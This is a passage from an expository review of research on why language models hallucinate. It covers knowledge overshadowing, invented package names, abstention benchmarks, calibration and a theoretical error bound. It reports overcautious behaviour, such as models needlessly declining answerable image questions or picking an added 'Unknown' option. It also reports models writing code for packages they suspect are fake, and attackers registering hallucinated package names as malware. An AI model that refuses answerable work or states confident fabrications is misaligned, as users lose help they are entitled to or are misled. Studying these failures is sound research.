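A model can also combine true statements into a false one. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "A famous singer in North Korea is" with "Kim Jong Un". Few people believe that Kim is a singer, so the model isn't imitating a common misconception. It strongly associates North Korea with its leader, and the word "singer" has too little influence on the answer. Zhang and colleagues call this overshadowing. It differs from simple rarity because a more frequent fact competes with the rare one.

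They measure it with two rates:

- RR, the recall rate, is how often the model gives the dominant answer when that answer is right.
- HR, the hallucination rate, is how often it gives the dominant answer when the prompt asks about the rarer fact.

The relative rate is R = HR/RR. Suppose a model names Kim 90% of the time when asked for a famous politician in North Korea, and 60% of the time when asked for a singer. Then R = 0.60/0.90, or about 67%. R is zero if the model never names Kim when asked for a singer, and 100% if it names him equally often for both prompts.

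Zhang and colleagues trained models on sequences of random tokens so that they could control how often each fact appeared. In a typical group, six statements share the same four tokens, and each adds its own fifth token. Five of the statements end in answer A, and the sixth ends in answer B. After training, the researchers gave the model the beginning of the sixth statement and counted how often it answered A. Because random tokens carry no meaning, the model could learn the difference only from these statements.

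They varied three quantities:

- Popularity, P, is the number of dominant statements for each rare one. It ranged from 2 to 100.
- Length, L, is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of the part that identifies the rare fact. It ranged from 1 to 100.
- Model size, S, ranged from 160 million to 13 billion parameters.

R rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of each:

R(P) = α log(P/P₀)

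R(L) = β log(L/L₀)

R(S) = γ log(S/S₀)

The Greek letters and the quantities with a zero are constants fitted to the data, so each doubling of P, L or S adds a fixed amount to R. This can hold only over a limited range, because R levels off once the model almost always gives the dominant answer.

The North Korea prompt has seven words. If each word is one token, "singer" is one token and the shared part is six, so L = (6 + 1)/1 = 7. Changing "singer" to "female pop singer" gives L = (6 + 3)/3 = 3. If popularity stayed the same, the formula predicts that R would fall by β log(7/3). A more specific description should make the model less likely to ignore what the user wants.

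GPT-4o made an error of this kind. When asked how likely a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box is to be alive when the box is opened, it correctly answered 0%. But when a longer prompt described the box in more detail, it answered 50%, as in the original thought experiment with a live cat. This is only one example, but the formulas also did well in a more systematic test. Zhang and colleagues used the lines fitted to random tokens to predict R for models that they trained further on sentences, mostly about invented facts, and the predictions were off by an average of 8% of the measured value.

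### Does overshadowing grow with size?

The evidence for popularity and length is much stronger than the evidence for size. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the same group, gives the underlying figures for a similar experiment. Within the Pythia family, average R rose from 77.3% at 160 million parameters to 82.1% at 2.8 billion, with almost no change up to 1.4 billion. Microsoft's Phi-2, also listed at 2.8 billion, averaged 88.7%, so the gap between two models of the same listed size was larger than the whole rise within Pythia. With 100 dominant statements for each rare one, R was lower in the largest Pythia model (92.7%) than in the smallest (95.8%).

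*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* derives a limit on a model's error for dominant facts, and this limit tightens as popularity and length increase. Zhang and colleagues take this as a reason why the dominant pattern spreads to cases where it is wrong. But they treat everything except popularity and length as constant, so the predicted effect of model size comes from experiments alone.

Those experiments also used far less data relative to model size than normal training does. The paper gives the size of the training set as 19.6 million tokens in one place and 1.96 million in another. Even with the larger figure, the 13-billion-parameter model had more than 600 parameters for every token. The largest Gemma 3 model, by contrast, had about 500 tokens for every parameter.

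Even a real rise in R wouldn't mean that larger models make more errors overall. The invented figures below are based on five questions about dominant facts for every question about a rarer one.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant fact: right answer (RR) | 50% | 90% |
| Rarer fact: dominant answer (HR) | 30% | 63% |
| Rarer fact: some other wrong answer | 50% | 2% |
| Rarer fact: right answer | 20% | 35% |
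| R = HR/RR | 60% | 70% |
| Error share over all questions | 55% | 19% |

The large model gets more questions of both kinds right. Its higher R means only that its remaining errors are more likely to be the dominant answer. Users may find those errors harder to notice because the answer belongs to a closely related question, but they will see fewer of them.

A partial replication suggests that the amount of training matters more. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, measured R throughout training in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, also with random tokens. R often climbed to nearly 100% early on and later fell to zero. Larger models began overshadowing sooner but recovered faster. Early in training, dominant facts account for most of the prediction error, so training mainly improves the model's predictions of those facts. Once the model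 has learned them, rare facts account for more of the remaining error, and training begins to reduce it.

This is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that larger models overshadow more. The two groups may have measured R at different stages of training, although Zhang and colleagues say they trained until the models stopped improving. Recovery in the replication took many passes over the same data and was slower when there were more rare facts to learn. A commercial model is trained on most of its text only once or a few times, so it may never fully recover on its rarest facts. Neither group measured R in a model above 13 billion parameters. Overshadowing seems to be a real cause of errors, but the evidence that scale makes it worse is weak.

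### Decoding that restores the ignored word

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called CoDA, which changes how a model chooses its next token and needs no further training. CoDA removes words from the prompt one at a time and compares the model's predictions with and without each word. If removing "singer" barely changes the predictions, the model is probably ignoring it. CoDA then favors answers that the missing word makes more likely:

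score(y) = log p(y | full prompt) − log p(y | prompt without the word)

Suppose Kim has a probability of 0.50 with the full prompt and 0.60 without "singer", while a real North Korean singer has 0.05 and 0.01. The ordinary method picks Kim. CoDA divides the first probability by the second, which gives 0.83 for Kim and 5 for the singer, and picks the singer. It considers only tokens with at least 1% of the top token's probability, to keep out absurd candidates.

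Zhang and colleagues tested CoDA on two models with 7 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference.

| Test | Llama 2 | Llama 2 with CoDA | Mistral | Mistral with CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proverbs with a changed ending | 28.8 | 41.9 | 31.3 | 42.5 |
| Times of invented events | 41.4 | 65.0 | 39.5 | 61.2 |
| Random-token associations | 20.8 | 46.8 | 21.6 | 49.5 |
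| Passages with a substituted answer | 8.5 | 26.8 | 12.6 | 27.7 |

These large gains came on tests where a strong association competes with the right answer, but on ordinary trivia from TriviaQA, Llama 2 improved only from 56.0% to 56.3%. Its score fell by 1.8 points on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and by 1.5 on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Checking each word also requires extra runs of the model. The method looks most useful for prompts with an unusual condition that the model tends to ignore, and it can help only if the right answer is already among the model's plausible candidates. It would do little for a popular misconception, where the model may account for every word of the question and still assign the false answer the highest probability.

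## Questions that have no true answer

Some questions have no right answer for a model to recall. The user may ask about something that doesn't exist, start from a false premise, leave out information the answer depends on, or ask about events after the model's training ended. Researchers count a response as abstention if the model points out the problem, asks for what is missing, or says it doesn't know. Any direct answer is wrong or a lucky guess, so storing more facts helps only if it makes such questions easier to recognize.

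### Why absence is hard to learn

Text mostly describes things that exist. Many textbooks explain that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will ever stop running, and that one theorem rules out an unlimited number of requests. But hardly anyone would write that there is no JavaScript package called dotenv-vault-lite. (A package is ready-made code that programmers install from a public registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python.)

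A model could also treat an unfamiliar name as evidence that the thing doesn't exist. This should work well for countries, because the training text mentions every real one many times. But registries hold millions of packages, most of which appear in few documents, so an unfamiliar name could easily belong to a real one. Unfamiliarity should become a better clue as models grow and store more rare names, but probably slowly, since accuracy on rare facts also improves slowly.

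*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) found that models treat nonexistent things much like rare ones. Jung and Gonen recombined pieces of real names into more than 60,000 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", and kept only those that never appear in a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens. Models that abstained more often on these names also tended to abstain more often on rare real ones (a correlation of 0.76). The correlation with abstention on common names was only 0.32.

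The form of the question also affects the error rate. With little thinking, gpt-oss-20b treated invented terms as real 4% of the time when asked whether they existed, but 73% of the time when asked where they came from or where someone had discovered them. The second kind of question assumes the thing exists, as most questions in the training text do. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) describes such failures as answering a different question from the one asked, for example by filling in missing details or treating a false statement as true.

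### Impossible algorithms and invented packages

*Refusing the Impossible* compares 270 coding requests that nobody can satisfy with 91 controls made solvable by a small edit, such as replacing an invented package with a real one that does the same job. Seventeen open models, with 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters, gave 6,137 responses. Claude Opus 4.6 graded them and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138.

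The models made something up on 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. The rest were acceptable answers, such as code that used the correct name of a misspelled package. Only one of 1,547 responses to the controls was a needless refusal, so these models have room to be much more skeptical. The table shows how often they made something up.

| Request | Up to 7 billion parameters | 14–32 billion | 80 billion or more |
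|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical impossibility | 84% | 49% | 32% |
| Plausible but nonexistent entity | 88% | 71% | 61% |
| npm and Rust packages only | 100% | 90% | 85% |

MiniMax-M3, with 428 billion parameters, accounts for much of the largest models' improvement on nonexistent entities. It made something up on only 31% of those requests, while the other four large models averaged just under 70%, about the same as the middle group. On npm and Rust packages, those four averaged about 94%. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the test, treated all 22 invented package names in those two registries as real. For one of them, dotenv-vault-lite, it supplied an install command, configuration options and a security tip. MiniMax-M3 also produced the longest reasoning, and on 28 of 361 prompts it used up its entire output budget without answering.

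The size groups also differ in age. The four smallest models date from 2023 and 2024, and the five largest from 2025 and 2026. The two gpt-oss models, which share a training recipe, improved slightly with size on theoretical impossibilities but not on nonexistent entities (79% for the smaller model and 80% for the larger). However, they are mixtures of experts that use 3.6 billion and 5.1 billion parameters per token, so they differ much less in computation than in total size. Qwen2.5-Coder, another pair from a single family and year, suggests a larger effect. It made something up on 69% of all impossible requests at 7 billion parameters and 37% at 32 billion. Size can therefore help within a family, although these overall figures don't show how much of the gain came from nonexistent packages.

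Models usually caught misspellings, going wrong on 14% of requests that misspelled a real package's name, compared with 94% of those that named an invented npm package. A misspelled name closely resembles one the model knows, while an invented name follows the usual naming patterns without closely matching any particular package. The comparison slightly favors misspellings, because a model that corrects the name can still do what the user wanted.

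The rate of made-up answers also varied with phrasing. It was 64% for requests presented as examples for internal documentation, compared with 43% for requests from someone learning the language and 44% for a "quick question". The gap between documentation and the two question-like phrasings was 21 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 34). Each request appeared in only one phrasing, so differences between the tasks may account for some of this gap. If the effect is real, a coding assistant that receives its instructions from work tickets is more likely to make up answers than a chatbot answering a student.

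In 19% of the failures, the output included a warning that the package might not exist or the task might be impossible, but the model wrote the code anyway. This share was 4% for the two weakest models and 29% for the three best. So some of the remaining errors happen even though the model has detected the problem.

### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, cover a wider range of questions. They combined 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, and sorted them into six scenarios:

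- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question rests on a false premise.
- The answer has changed since training.
- The answer depends on personal opinion.
- The background information lacks a necessary detail.
- The user's intention is unclear.

One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog whose prescription is 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Each dataset also includes questions that a model should answer. The main measure is recall, the share of questions on which the model abstained out of those where it should have.

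Average recall barely changed between the 8-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, but scores ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a set of medical ones. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that more accurate models abstained more often on math problems with missing information, but less often on questions whose answers had changed since training. Opposite trends like these can cancel out in an average. The grader, itself a small Llama model, was right on 88% of a hand-checked sample, which is accurate enough to rule out a large overall gain from size but not a small one.

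Post-training made more difference. Kirichenko and colleagues compared versions of Tülu 3 released after each stage of its post-training. Training on example answers and then on preferences between answers improved abstention in most scenarios, but worsened it when background information was missing, possibly because the examples included few such questions. The last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, reduced abstention overall.

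### Reasoning training and thinking time

To study that last stage more closely, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained to reason, one based on Llama 3.3 70B and the other on Qwen 2.5 32B, with the ordinary assistants they were built from. Reasoning training made abstention 24% worse on average, even on mathematics and science, the subjects it was meant to improve. When the researchers let the Qwen-based model reason for longer, it got more of the answerable questions right, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. A likely reason is that the rewards favor definite answers. If every training problem has a solution, the model is never rewarded for abstaining.

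The thinking text of reasoning models often contained doubts that the final answer left out. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five models math problems that lacked essential information or made no sense, and told them to reply "I don't know" to these. One problem asks for the value of an expression containing the symbol ⊗ without defining it. When the models failed to abstain, they either invented the missing detail or reasoned in circles until they ran out of tokens. Liu and colleagues also interrupted the models partway and asked for an answer, and in more than half of the circular cases the model abstained correctly at some point. By the end of the thinking, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal state could usually distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems with more than 80% accuracy.

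Larger models did better on these problems. Abstention rose from 21% at 7 billion parameters to 37% at 14 billion in one family, and from 47% at 8 billion to 54% at 14 billion in another. This fits the results on impossible algorithms. A model can find a gap in a math problem by working through the prompt, without needing outside knowledge such as which packages a registry contains.

Thinking has a different effect on false premises, which a model can check against stored facts. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) turned about 13,000 claims into prompts with five levels of presupposition, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence. Thinking raised overall accuracy by about 2 to 11 points, but the models still failed to challenge 26–42% of false claims, and 37–70% at the strongest wording.

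With thinking on, size made almost no difference to how often models rejected false claims: Qwen 3 8B rejected 67% and the 32-billion-parameter version 66%. Thinking also made the models more decisive in general. It raised the share of false claims that Qwen 3 8B rejected by 12.5 points but lowered the share of true claims it accepted by 7 points, so part of the apparent gain was a greater tendency to disagree. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 answers that supported false claims and found that small factual errors early in the thinking often led to a confident argument for the wrong conclusion.

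Reasoning doesn't have to reduce abstention. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward to favor efficient reasoning increased abstention. In PhantomBench, gpt-oss-20b also invented places for nonexistent terms less often with medium thinking (44%) than with low (73%), although these figures exclude responses that ran out of tokens.

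### Results for later models

Most of the models in AbstentionBench date from 2024, but later families don't improve steadily with size either. The table shows the share of PhantomBench questions that models answered as if an invented name were real, averaged over four kinds of question. "Terms" are technical expressions, and "entities" are things like events and conferences.

| Model | Invented terms | Invented entities |
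|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 15% | 27% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 7% | 19% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 13% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 4% | 10% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 10% | 27% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11% | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 22% | 21% |

In the Qwen family, errors fell as models grew to 14 billion parameters, then rose sharply in larger ones. The small Llama model did well partly because it often declines to answer in general. It also abstained fairly often on common, real concepts, and it declined most of the Wikipedia questions in tests by Bang and colleagues.

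Jung and Gonen also count any information about an invented term as an error, even though most readers could work out that "levamisole dermatitis" would be a skin inflammation linked to levamisole. A larger model that explains such compound terms well would score worse. But this strict grading can't explain why the larger Llama gave a location for 36% of invented entities and the smaller one for only 4%.

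For closed models, training seems to matter more than size. BullshitBench v2 (2026), by Peter Gostev, contains 100 nonsensical questions that use real technical vocabulary. In results reported by Arena, a website that compares AI models, the share of questions that models clearly rejected ranged from 2% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, though it was also one of the three graders, which may have helped its score slightly. The earlier Claude Opus 4.1 scored 43%, GPT-5.4 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37%. Among models of known size, larger ones tended to do better, but Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion parameters, rejected 78%, while DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion by Arena's count, rejected only 13%. Differences this large between models of similar size suggest that post-training is responsible.

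Newer models handle some kinds of unanswerable request much better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, as summarized in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, reports that when a request needed a tool the model didn't have, the model avoided pretending to use it in 85% of cases, compared with 26% for Claude Opus 4.6. When a prompt referred to a missing attachment, it avoided making up the contents in 94% of cases. Its score on false premises was only 80%, up from 76%. Recognizing a false premise requires knowledge of the world, while a missing file or tool can be detected from the model's input alone. An automated audit in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Mythos 5.1 found that this model made up inputs significantly less often than earlier models.

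Recent models with tools can also be too cautious. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests models on questions to be answered from satellite images and lets them reply that the evidence is insufficient. Ten models gave this reply in at least 30 of the 36 runs where it was correct. But three GPT-6 models also gave it in 30–43% of runs on answerable recognition questions, mostly without looking at an image. Claude Opus 5.5 consistently answered between a third and just over half of the questions that each of these models always declined.

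### Packages that models suggest themselves

*Refusing the Impossible* tested only open models without tools, and the user always supplied the false name. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave ordinary programming requests to five recent models, four of them closed, and checked whether the packages they chose existed. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions referred to packages that didn't exist. In a 2024 study with the same prompts, commercial models averaged 5.2% and the best scored 3.6%, so the best models had made little or no progress in two years. Open models averaged 21.7% in the earlier study, while DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the new one, scored 4.8%. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented slightly fewer packages than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6.

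DeepSeek V3.2 invented only 2.9% of the JavaScript packages it suggested, but it accepted every invented npm package in *Refusing the Impossible*. The tests differ in other ways, but the risk seems much greater when a user confidently mentions a package than when the user leaves the choice to the model.

### Events after training

A model that has never encountered a name can't tell from its parameters alone whether the name refers to something fictional or something new. Training it to reject unfamiliar names can therefore lead it to deny that real things exist. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models with questions about web pages written after the models' training ended. Without access to documents, the models denied the premise of the question in 32% of their responses, even though the pages contained the answers. Nine of the 14 model families denied the premise more often than they said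 they didn't know. Supplying documents from a single search reduced the share of denials to 14%.

A model may also give an answer that was once correct but is now out of date. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, tried to address this in the training data. It changed the target answer to "I don't know" for questions about current statistics, policies or product details that gave no date or version. This teaches a model to recognize facts that tend to change, but not which ones have changed, and it may stop the model from correctly answering some questions about things that stayed the same.

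### Registry checks, training and prompts

Invented packages are the easiest of these errors to catch automatically. An assistant can check the registry for each package its code uses before showing the code. This works better than searching for a scholarly reference, because no single catalog lists every publication, but a public package that isn't in npm can't be installed from there. An assistant that runs its own code would usually notice a missing package at the install step.

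A lookup still misses some failures. In *Refusing the Impossible*, 18% of the failures on nonexistent entities used only real code and attached the fictional name to it. A lookup can also wrongly flag correct code, because some packages have one name in code and another in the registry. Churilov found that this mismatch explained 26 of the 127 names in an earlier list of invented names.

A package name that exists may still be dangerous, because attackers can register names that models tend to invent and wait for someone to install them. About 1% of the invented names in Churilov's study appeared in a registry within six months, and at least 23 names that the models suggested had once belonged to malware. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a checker that also looks for suspicious package details. About half of the 179 names it flagged did exist, including "pil", which is easily confused with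 the widely used Pillow. A flag therefore calls for a closer look but doesn't prove that the model invented the name.

Missing information and false premises can't be looked up in a registry. Developers can add unanswerable questions to post-training, and *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses rewards to teach a model to answer "I don't know". Liu and colleagues monitor the model's internal state during thinking and encourage it to abstain when there are signs that it has recognized the problem as unanswerable. In the one Llama-based model they tested, abstention on unanswerable problems rose from 17% to 61%, while accuracy on answerable ones fell by about one point. Their tests covered mathematics, where the clues are in the prompt, so the method may help much less with invented names.

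Using a system prompt, which gives a model standing instructions, takes fewer resources. When Kirichenko and colleagues used such a prompt to list the situations that call for abstention, the models abstained more often without many more needless refusals. Other tests found larger drawbacks. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that checking questions for false premises makes ordinary answers worse if the checker is weak.

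Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added "Unknown" as a third option to true-or-false logic questions that all had a definite answer. Accuracy dropped by 19.8 points on average, and three models chose the new option 34.5% of the time. Using an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" as the third option had nearly the same effect, so the models were partly reacting to the presence of a third option. The effect was weaker in larger models, and adding "Unknown" to ordinary multiple-choice questions changed little.

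Some of these abstentions did avoid errors. When Ling and colleagues removed the extra option, the models answered about 66% of the questions they had abstained on correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. For every 100 questions asked, the option prevented roughly 23 right answers and 12 wrong ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

A simpler approach for invented names is to ask the model whether the thing exists before asking about it. In PhantomBench, this check would have caught most of gpt-oss-20b's errors, but Gemma 3 12B still classified a third of the invented terms and almost half of the invented entities as real when asked directly.

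## Guessing instead of saying "I don't know"

A question about a real person's birthday has a true answer, unlike a question about an invented software package. But a model that hasn't stored the date can still only give a plausible answer or abstain, just as it can with the invented package. To abstain at the right times, a model needs some signal of how likely its answer is to be right, and post-training that makes it act on that signal. Larger models have usually stored more answers, but it is much less clear that they are better at abstaining when they haven't stored one.

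### Calibration error

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which the forecast was a 70% chance of rain. To test a language model in the same way, researchers sort its answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. The usual measure is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

calibration error = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

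Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It is 90% confident in each of 60 answers and gets 45 of them right, or 75%. It is 50% confident in each of the other 40 and gets 24 right, or 60%. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13. The model's average confidence is 74% and its overall accuracy is 69%. These differ by only 5 points because underconfidence in the second group partly offsets overconfidence in the first.

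A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that a model can abstain well. A model that reports 70% confidence in every answer, and is right 70% of the time, has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence can't be used to pick out the wrong answers. Researchers therefore also measure the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This measure, called AUROC, is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation.

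### Does calibration improve with size?

"Confidence" can mean the probability a model assigns to the tokens of its answer, the share of repeated attempts that give the same answer, or a numerical rating the model outputs when prompted. Studies of model size reach different conclusions partly because they measure different kinds of confidence.

Early work mostly used token probabilities to measure a model's confidence. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported that these probabilities became better calibrated on multiple-choice questions as models grew. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that post-training could weaken calibration. The base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but the match was weaker after post-training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites several later papers that found the same effect.

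*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest recent comparison. It covers 80 models, with 0.6 billion to 671 billion parameters, tested on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice exam questions. Larger models were generally better calibrated, but the gains leveled off. In the Qwen 3 family, the 8-billion-parameter model was competitive with much larger ones, while the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models were often close to chance at separating their own right answers from wrong ones. Models were also better calibrated on subjects that need reasoning, such as mathematics, than on law and history, which depend more on stored facts.

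Tao and colleagues found that post-training improved calibration in Qwen 3. This seems to contradict the GPT-4 result, but the two used different measures. The GPT-4 plots show the probability of a single answer letter. Tao and colleagues averaged token probabilities over the whole response, including some brief reasoning, so their figure also reflects how predictable the wording was. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that such choices of measure can change which kind of confidence looks better, even for the same answers.

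Larger models may also look better calibrated because they are right more often. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) removed this advantage by comparing three models, of 8 to 14 billion parameters, only on the 1,436 MMLU-Pro questions where all three gave the same answer. Each model was 54% accurate on these questions, and the larger ones had worse confidence scores. But all three models chose the same wrong answers in this set, so those answers are probably more plausible than most errors. Three models are also too few to establish a trend.

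### Agreement between repeated attempts

The most informative study on factual questions is *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025). They asked models each question 50 times and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence, and counted the model as right if that group's answer was right. They ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of math problems and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA).

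Base models that answered directly were well calibrated at nearly every size, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. Accuracy and calibration error were uncorrelated. A small base model gets fewer answers right than a large one, but its answers also vary more between attempts, so its confidence is lower too.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by how base models are trained. Suppose that whenever a model gives the same answer in 70% of attempts, it is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of its most frequent answer in all these cases would improve its predictions of the training text. If that adjustment is easy to learn, training should already have made it. The model must have some internal estimate of what it is about to answer, but it doesn't need to know the correct answer.

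This reasoning applies only to training that rewards accurate prediction. Reinforcement learning rewards good answers instead, and many of the post-trained models were overconfident. In a comparison of three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the base version and a version trained on example responses were fairly well calibrated, but a third, further trained on preferences between responses, was much worse.

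Step-by-step reasoning also broke the pattern on math problems, because a model can't predict its final answer before working through the problem. Base models became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many attempts reached a different one. Tao and colleagues found that models with reasoning switched on were better calibrated, but they measured the confidence of a single response rather than agreement between attempts.

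### Stated confidence

Users rarely see token probabilities or 50 attempts at an answer, so a model's stated confidence may be the only confidence signal they get. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) asked 11 post-trained models for an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100. The table shows the results for Qwen 2.5 on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA.

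| Parameters | Accuracy | Calibration error | Separation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.477 |
| 1.5 billion | 42.9% | 0.412 | 0.495 |
| 3 billion | 59.0% | 0.389 | 0.537 |
| 7 billion | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.581 |
| 14 billion | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.629 |

Calibration error fell by about 80% between the smallest and largest models because accuracy rose closer to stated confidence, which hardly changed. Median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests that Shen used. The separation scores improved only from chance to slightly above it. On a set of school science questions, Gemma 3 12B got 89% right with a separation score of 0.51, so its stated confidence was almost useless for identifying the 11% it got wrong.

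(Shen also found that the correct option came first in every question of this version of TruthfulQA. A model that always picked the first option would have scored 100%, so Shen shuffled the options before testing.)

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports a similar pattern in mathematics. After ordinary reinforcement learning, Qwen 3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters had accuracies of 46%, 66% and 72% and calibration errors of 0.39, 0.22 and 0.17. If the models were mostly overconfident, these figures imply an average confidence of 85–89% at all three sizes. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) reports that average confidence was near 100% across Qwen 3 models from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters after a standard form of distillation, which trains a model using another model's outputs as a guide.

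Two other papers qualify the idea that bigger models are better calibrated. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that confidence estimates were mildly more robust to changes in wording in larger models, though the improvement varied between models and methods. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) found that in several model families, calibration became more uneven across kinds of input as models grew. A large model that is well calibrated on average may therefore still be badly overconfident on some topics.

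### The "Is it valid?" theorem

"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate", by Kalai and Vempala, shows that a well-calibrated base model must sometimes state falsehoods about certain kinds of facts. The result holds for any architecture and even when the training text has no errors. Kalai and colleagues extended it to questions and abstentions in the 2025 preprint described at the start. A later version of the preprint appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations".

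Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones, with |V| and |E| for their numbers. Assume that the training text contains only valid statements. In the sorting test introduced earlier, half the statements come from that text, half are random members of E, and the model accepts those to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|. If err_iiv is the share of statements it sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?") and err is the probability that the model generates a falsehood, then

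err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration, the gap between how often the model generates statements above the threshold and how often such statements occur in the training text. Training should make this gap small, because if it were large, scaling the probabilities of those statements up or down would improve the model's predictions.

The proof takes only a few steps:

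1. The sorting can accept a false statement. Each one it accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of E that it accepts is at most the probability that the model generates one of those statements.
2. It can also reject a valid statement. The share of the training text that it rejects is, to within δ, the probability that the model generates something at or below the threshold.
3. Whatever the model generates at or below the threshold is either false or valid. The valid part has a probability of at most |V|/|E|, since there are at most |V| such statements and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|.
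4. Adding the two shares gives at most err + |V|/|E| + δ. Each share applies to half of the test, so their sum is twice err_iiv.

For a person whose birthday is missing from the training text, one date is true and 364 are false. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it classifies them all as false. It is wrong only about the true date, which makes err_iiv one half. Since δ is zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%, so the bound is almost exact here.

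The number of parameters doesn't appear in the bound, so size can matter only through the other terms, mainly err_iiv. When validity follows a pattern, a better model can tell valid outputs from invalid ones more accurately. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly found one. A larger model can also store more of the facts in its training text, so the bound is consistent with the gains on rare facts. But even a larger model can't tell true birthdays from false ones if the text gives no clue.

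### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing to estimate how often a model will be asked about a fact that wasn't in its training text. Suppose the text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthdays appear only once. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of further statements from the same source would be about people whose birthdays haven't appeared at all. If questions follow the same distribution as the text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

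The theorem uses the facts that appear once only to calculate the guaranteed error rate. The guaranteed errors are about people who never appear in the training data, and a model may remember some of the birthdays it saw once. The theorem also subtracts correction terms that depend on the number of training statements, N. The largest is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N. With 100 million statements, the guaranteed error rate is about 18% instead of 20%. With a million, it is about 8%, and with 1,000 the theorem gives no guarantee.

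Kalai and colleagues also prove that an algorithm exists whose error rate is close to the share of facts seen once, so no stronger bound of this kind is possible. But that algorithm would have to store all its training data perfectly. Real models do worse because they also forget facts or fail to recall them.

Unlike more parameters, more training data can change the result. New text that repeats known birthdays lowers the share of birthdays that appear only once, but text about new people can raise it. New text usually does both, so the share could fall slowly even as the data grows quickly.

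A model that always abstains has a δ of about 1 because it generates a response that the training text almost never contains. The bound then falls to zero or below, so it doesn't constrain the model. This kind of miscalibration is harmless, and it doesn't prevent a model from stating accurate confidence when asked. So a loss of calibration in post-training isn't always a bad sign, since it could come from useful abstentions rather than overconfident answers.

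Kalai and colleagues reject both the claim that confabulation is inevitable and the claim that only large models can avoid it. A small model with no information about Estonian villages could decline every question about them, while a larger model with information about a few has the harder task of identifying which questions it can answer.

### How scoring rewards guessing

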